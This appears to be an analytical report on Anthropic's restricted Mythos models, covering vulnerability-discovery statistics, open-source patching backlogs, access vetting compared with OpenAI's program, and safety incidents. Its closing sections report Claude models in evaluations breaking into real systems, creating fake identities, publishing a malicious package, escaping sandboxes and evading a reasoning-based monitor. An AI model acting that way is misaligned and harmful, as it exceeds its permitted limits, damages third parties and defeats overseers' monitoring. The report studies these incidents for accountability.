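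Companies usually publish a CVE for their own product when they release the fix. So the rise suggests that large software makers have been fixing many more serious flaws than before, even though Anthropic's records don't show it.

How much of the rise is due to Mythos is harder to determine. Epoch AI's data use the publication date, which can be months after discovery. More people were also looking for bugs, and OpenAI started a similar program for trusted defenders in May. Across all organizations, not just the notable 21, the monthly total kept rising, from 5,923 in March to 17,004 in October. By then many models could find flaws. The best scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

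### Better models or more searching

Epoch AI's other analysis, a review by Ho, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The estimate uses an index that combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test writing exploits. Scores on the index had risen at a roughly steady rate since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

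Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal. Ho says this was because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and because both models were already close to the maximum score on several older benchmarks.

Ho used CVE counts to measure discovery, having found no source-code benchmark that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Serious flaws from the 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and that much searching with an older model would also have turned up more flaws. Ho also cites the startup AISLE, which says that some small, publicly downloadable models can spot a number of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

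The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling the belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws "just not true". Ho's evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, and it indicates that Mythos Preview makes fewer false reports and judges severity better. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real, which saves work for the people confirming it.

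### From discovery to an installed repair

Repairs to open-source software are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a dashboard of its own scanning. A scan first produces candidates, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produces, before anyone has checked them. Outside security firms review the candidates and privately notify the maintainers of the affected program. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write or adapt a patch, and release a new version, which users then have to install.

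Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, and built an exploit that forged certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. Anthropic explained in May that an attacker could have used a forged certificate to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. By then wolfSSL had a patch for the flaw, which had been assigned the identifier CVE-2026-5194. But a company that builds wolfSSL into its routers, for example, has to add the new version to its own software and send an update to every router, and some owners will never install it.

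Anthropic's dashboard does not track this last step. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* noted that the label "patched upstream" means the maintainers have made a fix, which may not have reached most users. The table compares the figures eWeek gave for May with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
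| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Most of the candidate flaws have not yet been reviewed. By November the security firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those as real, leaving about 31,600 unchecked. If the same share of the rest were real, that would be nearly 30,000 more flaws, but the firms may have checked the most convincing candidates first.

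Between about 900 and 4,100 confirmed flaws had also not yet been reported to maintainers, depending on how many of Anthropic's direct reports the outside firms had confirmed. Maintainers had received 1,862 reports after outside review and another 3,225 directly from Anthropic, which warns that the direct reports may contain false positives. Part of the delay is deliberate, because Anthropic agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports.

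The maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched 629, about 12% of all the reports they had received. In May the share was 6%. Maintainers are probably keeping up better than the 12% suggests, because false reports need no patch and more than half of the reports were less than two months old.

### The dispute over 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, counted far fewer fixes, 217 in total and only 15 since September. Poireault (2026) repeated the 217 figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* and described all 37,966 candidates as Glasswing findings, although they come from Anthropic's own scanning.

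The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that is separate from the dashboard totals. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in early September and 629 in November, an increase of 208. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger listed only 202 fixes when the dashboard showed 421, and suspected careless record-keeping. Cornelißen checked VulnCheck's November analysis against the dashboard and found that some of the criticism holds up and some rests on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers.

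The ledger may lag partly because Anthropic keeps the details of each flaw secret at first. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the report that reveals nothing about the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic normally withholds the technical details for 45 days after a patch so that users can update, and it has updated the ledger only in occasional batches. A recent fix may therefore appear in the total long before its ledger entry changes.

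Garrity also found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026 up to early November. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number should also be low if the program gets flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. The low number doesn't prove that the program worked either, because attackers ignore most published vulnerabilities.

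### False alarms, duplicates and severity

VulnCheck's criticism is stronger on the burden the reports place on maintainers. The clearest example is curl, a data-transfer program that much other software relies on. Mythos Preview's first search of curl produced five reports, only one of which described a real vulnerability, and it was minor. According to Poireault, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports by November and assessed 34. Of those, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were undecided.

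Stenberg rejected 19 of the 25 reports that had received a verdict, or 76%, whereas Anthropic's reviewers had rejected only about 6% of theirs. One reason is that the curl reports came through OSS Scanner, which skips human review. Another is that curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and when few real flaws remain, even an accurate model's reports will contain a high proportion of false alarms. Most projects have had much less scrutiny and should see better results, but the curl figures suggest that the 94.2% rate should not be applied to reports that nobody has reviewed.

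VulnCheck also questions that rate because the ledger contains more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The duplicates aren't evidence against the rate, since a flaw that two people find is still real. The withdrawn findings might be, but even if all of them were false alarms, they would make up less than 6% of the ledger's 7,349 entries.

The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 by November. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own scanning, but Garrity had predicted that other people would find many of the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. In 18 earlier cases, maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. If other defenders are finding the same flaws, attackers may be finding them too.

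Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among the findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. If a maintainer used Claude's ratings to decide which of 50 reports to fix first, nearly all the reports would look urgent.

### The Cyber Mission and OSS Scanner

In August, before the latest of these figures, Anthropic announced $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. The credits fund patching known flaws, automating repairs, and redesigning programs so that whole classes of attack no longer work. This supports repair more directly than more scanning would, but the credits only cover model use and don't pay for maintainers' time.

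On 8 October, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a long-term effort that starts with critical infrastructure and open-source software. In the announcement, it said that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The infrastructure program covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Anthropic enlisted 11 firms for this work, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026).

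OSS Scanner, the free scanning service launched the same day, is meant to avoid the shortage of reviewers. Projects that sign up receive the model's reports as soon as a scan finishes, without a human checking them first. Maintainers learn of real flaws sooner, but they also have to sort out the false reports, as Stenberg did. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that keep up with their verified reports of serious flaws. A small team of volunteers with a long backlog would therefore get little from it. The service accepts established projects whose security matters to many users.

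From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will also give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw before publishing it, and 45 days for other flaws. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company reasons that AI models now help write repairs and that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing the full technical details.

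A deadline puts pressure on maintainers who ignore reports, but it doesn't give responsive maintainers more time to write patches. If a project misses its deadline, attackers can read about a flaw that still has no patch. Anthropic will therefore negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run power plants. The new deadlines also don't apply to OSS Scanner's unreviewed reports. Some serious flaws have already passed the old 90-day limit without a public report, and Anthropic is giving the maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the details.

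## Why Anthropic restricts Mythos, and the objections

Anthropic's case for releasing one model in two versions has four premises:

1. The model is skilled enough to help people carry out serious cyberattacks or make biological weapons.
2. Security teams and medical researchers need the same skills for legitimate work.
3. Strong safeguards make a version of the model safe enough for the public.
4. Vetting can pick out legitimate professionals reliably enough to give them a version with fewer safeguards.

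If all four are true, it makes sense to sell Fable to everyone and supply Mythos only to vetted users. Anthropic writes on the Fable product page that the model's skills in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry "could be misused to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons". Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), adds that Fable has strong safeguards, "which allows us to make it available to all users".

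Anthropic made the four claims at different times. In April it kept Mythos Preview from the public, so it did not yet claim that safeguards could make such a model safe to sell. It made that claim in June, when its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as "safe for general use". Vetting became more important in October, when Anthropic began letting security teams apply for Mythos without an invitation.

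Anthropic also argues that restricting cybersecurity access gives defenders time to fix software flaws. In August, it wrote that Project Glasswing had given them "a window of time" before similar models became public or reached criminals. The extra time helps because a fixed flaw usually stays fixed. If the hospital repairs its leaky results page this month, criminals with a better model next year can't use that flaw. Biology has no close equivalent, because developing a gene therapy doesn't make it any harder to build a weapon. The biology restrictions therefore depend on the risk of misuse alone, and there is no obvious date when Anthropic could lift them.

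### How much evidence each premise has

The claim that the model could help attackers is best supported in cybersecurity. Outside researchers have measured how well Mythos Preview writes exploits, and Ho found a real jump. Claude models running without cybersecurity safeguards have also broken into real organizations' systems during tests that went wrong, which is better evidence of attacking ability than a benchmark score.

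The evidence on biology is weaker. For version 5.2, Anthropic had teams work for 16 hours on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the system card passages Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

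But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new an idea is. The exercise suggests Mythos saves skilled people a lot of time, but it doesn't show that someone could use the model to build a weapon. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached CB-2, the higher of the company's two biological risk thresholds, but wants to know what result would have changed that decision.

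In August, Anthropic defended its strict biology filters by arguing that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", so frustrating users was acceptable. This argument doesn't require misuse to be likely, and it is sound when the possible harm is very large. But it could justify almost any restriction if nobody estimates the likelihood, so the lack of a threshold for likelihood matters.

Hardly anyone disputes that defenders can use the same skills. Anthropic's further claim in October, that defenders need "the best tools and most powerful capabilities", is less certain. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 found about 10% more known flaws than Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1's large lead over Opus 5 was in writing exploits, which Defense Access doesn't allow. The looser safeguards may therefore help many Defense members more than the stronger model does.

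The evidence that safeguards make Fable safe enough is mixed. Anthropic paid outside companies to attack Fable 5.1, and they got very little out of the model. The claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are equally robust comes from Anthropic itself. Whether Fable is safe enough also depends on how much risk the public should accept, and Anthropic alone makes that judgment.

Anthropic's figures on false alarms also need careful reading. In September, it said that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because Fable 5.1 was now allowed to search for vulnerabilities. Part of the reduction therefore came from a change in the rules rather than a more accurate filter.

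Vetting has the least evidence behind it. The CVP help page describes the checks in detail but does not give the number of applicants Anthropic rejects, members it has removed, or members who have misused the model. A hired team could test the checks, much as outside firms test the filters, by submitting false applications with invented companies or borrowed credentials and counting how many succeed.

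Outsiders often have only Anthropic's documents to work from. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the June system card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It examined how transparent and verifiable the reporting was but did not test the models.

### Structured and differential access

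Researchers had proposed both parts of this arrangement before Mythos existed. In 2022 Toby Shevlane described "structured access", in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets people use it through a controlled interface. The developer can then limit what the model does, look for misuse and cut off a user. A developer that publishes the model's weights loses these controls, because anyone can copy the weights and run the model privately. Fable, Mythos and nearly every other commercial model use structured access.

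"Differential access" means giving some groups more access than others. A 2025 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied the idea to cyber defense. It proposed that developers open low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default, while still finding ways to supply defenders. Anthropic has moved Mythos along this range, from a short list of invited organizations in April to managed access through the CVP.

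Differential access can help only if defenders act on what they learn. A hospital that receives a list of 50 flaws and fixes none is no safer, and attackers now have a reason to steal the list.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI restricts its strongest cybersecurity tools in a similar way. AppSec Santa (2026), a software-security site, reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April. TechCrunch noted at the time that OpenAI had criticized Anthropic for limiting Mythos. The table compares Anthropic's program with the terms on OpenAI's application form.

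| | Anthropic's CVP | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations; individuals for Defense Access only | Business customers and cybersecurity specialists |
| Checks | Photo ID, company registration details, a description of the work; proof of testing experience or authority in the higher tiers | Government-issued ID, basic company information, a description of the intended use |
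| Allowed work | Depends on the tier | Legitimate, defensive and authorized security work |
| Forbidden uses | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, requests with a stated malicious purpose | Unauthorized access, credential theft, data theft, harmful malware, social engineering, denial-of-service attacks, help to sanctioned entities |
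| Use by others | Separate approval for each service or product | The customer's own staff only; sharing or selling access needs written consent |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Activity that breaks Anthropic's policies | Whatever OpenAI considers necessary for safety, security or its business |

Before applicants start, Anthropic sorts them by the kind of work they do. OpenAI's form has no such tiers, and the company's terms depend more on whether a particular activity is authorized and harmless. Both companies would let a tester analyze malware but forbid using it on a stranger's network.

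OpenAI also puts more of the financial risk on its customers. If someone uses a customer's approved login to break the program's terms and a victim sues OpenAI, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limit on liability. This gives customers a strong reason to guard their logins.

Government teams can apply for a separate variant, which does not cover offensive operations or ordinary corporate security. Contractors can use it only to support approved government work. Anthropic instead includes the US government in its Specialized tier, where approved teams may run authorized attack tests on critical systems.

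OpenAI says that its checks won't prevent all misuse, but that they reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards. This claim is more modest, and probably more accurate, than the premise that vetting separates legitimate users from the rest. AppSec Santa takes OpenAI's change of course as a sign that the industry has stopped arguing about the nature of the problem. Two competitors adopting the same policy is some evidence that the risk is real, but both benefit commercially from selling a product that customers must qualify for.

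### A private company decides who counts as a defender

Rejected CVP applicants can reapply, but Anthropic's help page mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company. A security firm that is refused access could lose clients to competitors that already use Mythos.

Anthropic replies in part that its rules are public. A testing firm can read which accreditations count before it applies, and can point to a public registry to prove it has one. The process can also be quick. Under the older version of the program, AppSec Santa's author had work blocked in the morning and was approved that afternoon. The speed was convenient for an honest researcher, but it also means that Anthropic decided within a few hours.

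Giving the decision to a government wouldn't necessarily make it fairer. The US government ordered both models shut off in June in a letter that gave no details of the security concern. An independent panel that heard appeals would answer the objection better than leaving the decision to either Anthropic or a government, and it wouldn't have to handle the thousands of routine cases.

Customers also depend on Anthropic after approval. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis by the business research firm Forrester, calls the safeguards a control that customers rely on but don't operate. If the hospital builds its nightly malware checks around Mythos and Anthropic then tightens a filter, the checks could fail even though nobody at the hospital has changed anything. A sensible customer would keep a second model ready, but that model may be worse at the job.

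### Safety depends on monitoring

CVP members must let Anthropic keep their data "so that we can help monitor and mitigate cyber misuse". A security team's data is unusually sensitive because a month of a penetration tester's conversations could amount to a guide to breaking into the tester's employer. Anyone who stole these records from Anthropic could have such guides for many organizations at once.

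Anthropic plans to address these concerns with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would have customers store the records themselves. A thief would then have to break into each customer's systems separately. Automated monitoring will continue, so the plan addresses concerns about storage better than concerns about monitoring.

Some organizations are exempt from retention, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument. If stored records are necessary to catch misuse, Anthropic could miss misuse by the exempt organizations. If they aren't, it is harder to justify requiring them for a small charity's security team. Anthropic could reasonably say that it knows the exempt customers well and that live filters still apply to them, but it would then be trusting large, familiar customers more than small ones.

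### Small and foreign defenders

In June, Forrester wrote that the divide between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity had widened, because Mythos required both approval and a lot of money. The price has since fallen, and an individual with a Pro subscription can now apply. Forrester's broader point about cost still partly holds, because customers tend to use more of a model as it gets cheaper, which can raise their total bills.

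The rules for Red Team Access are harder on small operators. Only organizations qualify, so a tester who works alone can't get Mythos to write exploits, however good their record is. This restriction makes impersonation harder, because it is easier to invent one expert than a registered company, but it also shuts out some very capable people.

Anthropic tries to reach the rest indirectly. In August it argued that hospitals and utilities already buy security products, so the fastest way to help them is to put Mythos inside those products. By then it had also donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations to support volunteer programmers. Unlike its larger fund of model credits, this money can pay for people's time.

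Foreign applicants face a different difficulty. The CVP has no rule against them and accepts passports as identification, but Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government. A Danish electricity company that wanted to test attacks on its own grid would have to pass a review involving a foreign government, and might have to reveal which parts of the grid worried it most. Some operators will prefer to go without access. Anthropic's argument does not depend on the reviewer being American, and a company in an allied country might accept a review by its own government more readily.

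### Rival models shorten the head start

Restricting access gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. If Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits in April, as Ho roughly estimated, a model that kept to the trend would have caught up around November, when Mythos 5.2 came out. The original head start is probably over or nearly so. But each new Mythos model can extend the lead, so restricting version 5.2 may still help defenders even if restricting its predecessors no longer does.

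Rival models with restricted access don't end defenders' head start, since criminals would have to get past OpenAI's checks too. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are a greater problem because nobody vets their users and a skilled user can remove their safeguards. Once such a model writes exploits as well as Mythos does, restricting Mythos would mostly inconvenience defenders.

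The restriction can still be justified, because even a temporary advantage can be worth having. But Anthropic should loosen the rules as comparable skills become publicly available. It has done so at least once, when it let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws.

How defenders used the time is less clear. Glasswing partners reported 129,000 vulnerabilities, but by November open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. A longer head start would help defenders only if the number of repairs kept growing.

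### Access can leak

Vetting also fails if outsiders gain an approved user's access. News reports described unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced it, when only a small group of organizations was supposed to have the model. The CVP admits many more users, including individuals, so there are more logins to steal.

Anthropic's stricter login rules protect well against phishing but less well against an approved employee who misuses the model or lets a friend use it. Defense Access is the most exposed to such misuse because it requires no background checks and, on a Team plan, extends to people who do no security work.

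A stolen login does less damage than stolen model weights. Anthropic can cancel the login, and until it does, the thief is still subject to the filters of that member's tier. If someone stole the weights, Anthropic could not revoke access and the filters would be gone. The damage from a leaked Defense login is therefore limited, but a leaked Specialized login is much worse, which is a good reason to cap that tier at 25 users per organization.

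### When the model goes beyond its task

All of these objections concern people. Vetting can establish that a user is honest, but it can't stop the model from doing something the user never asked for.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. Anthropic called this behavior severe in October. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported that it included creating fake identities and submitting malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

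On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own tests, where it found three similar incidents. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. A further search of about 481 million records turned up nothing else as serious.

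In all four incidents, Claude was working on a hacking exercise and the instructions said it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organizations' systems. Mythos 5 behaved worst, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

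Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that the systems were real, and in repeated runs it usually carried on even when researchers made the evidence clearer, stopping only when it was unmistakable. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the change is a reason to treat its first account of any incident as provisional.

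Later models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic has since added tests for this kind of behavior, and Mowshowitz's review of the 5.2 system card includes a section on whether the model publishes harmful packages.

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Red Team members, however, use Mythos to carry out cyberattacks with the system owner's permission. Anthropic also found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but the CVP loosens those classifiers. Some of them may still work under Red Team Access, and Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behavior reliably, but vetted users have less of this protection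 than members of the public using Fable.

One type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's written reasoning, which gave the impression that nothing real was at stake.

Kovacs reports that version 5.2 was less prone to escaping its sandbox in controlled tests. Mythos 5.1 had exploited a weakness in one outside tester's sandbox to read files beyond it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested Claude models in deliberately weak sandboxes with something useful outside. Recent models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

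These rates come from tests designed to elicit the behavior, so they don't predict how often a model would reach outside its sandbox in customers' everyday use. They are most useful for comparing precautions. Simple measures, such as telling the model what the sandbox is for and what the rules are, cut the rate by up to 96%. A 96% cut would reduce 30 cases in 100 to about one. The limits on outbound network traffic in the two higher CVP tiers would also help contain both a model and a dishonest employee.

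Another weakness of these tests is that the model may notice it is being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card contains little information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

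A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make its results look better or worse. It may behave well to pass the test, which would make its scores too favorable. But Mythos 5 did its worst damage while writing that nothing around it was real, and in the simulated exercise the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. Believing they were being tested may have made these models' results look worse than their behavior in real work.

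METR, the nonprofit that also tested Mythos 5.2, has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. Anthropic is giving it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR's findings may provide the first detailed outside check on Anthropic's explanation.
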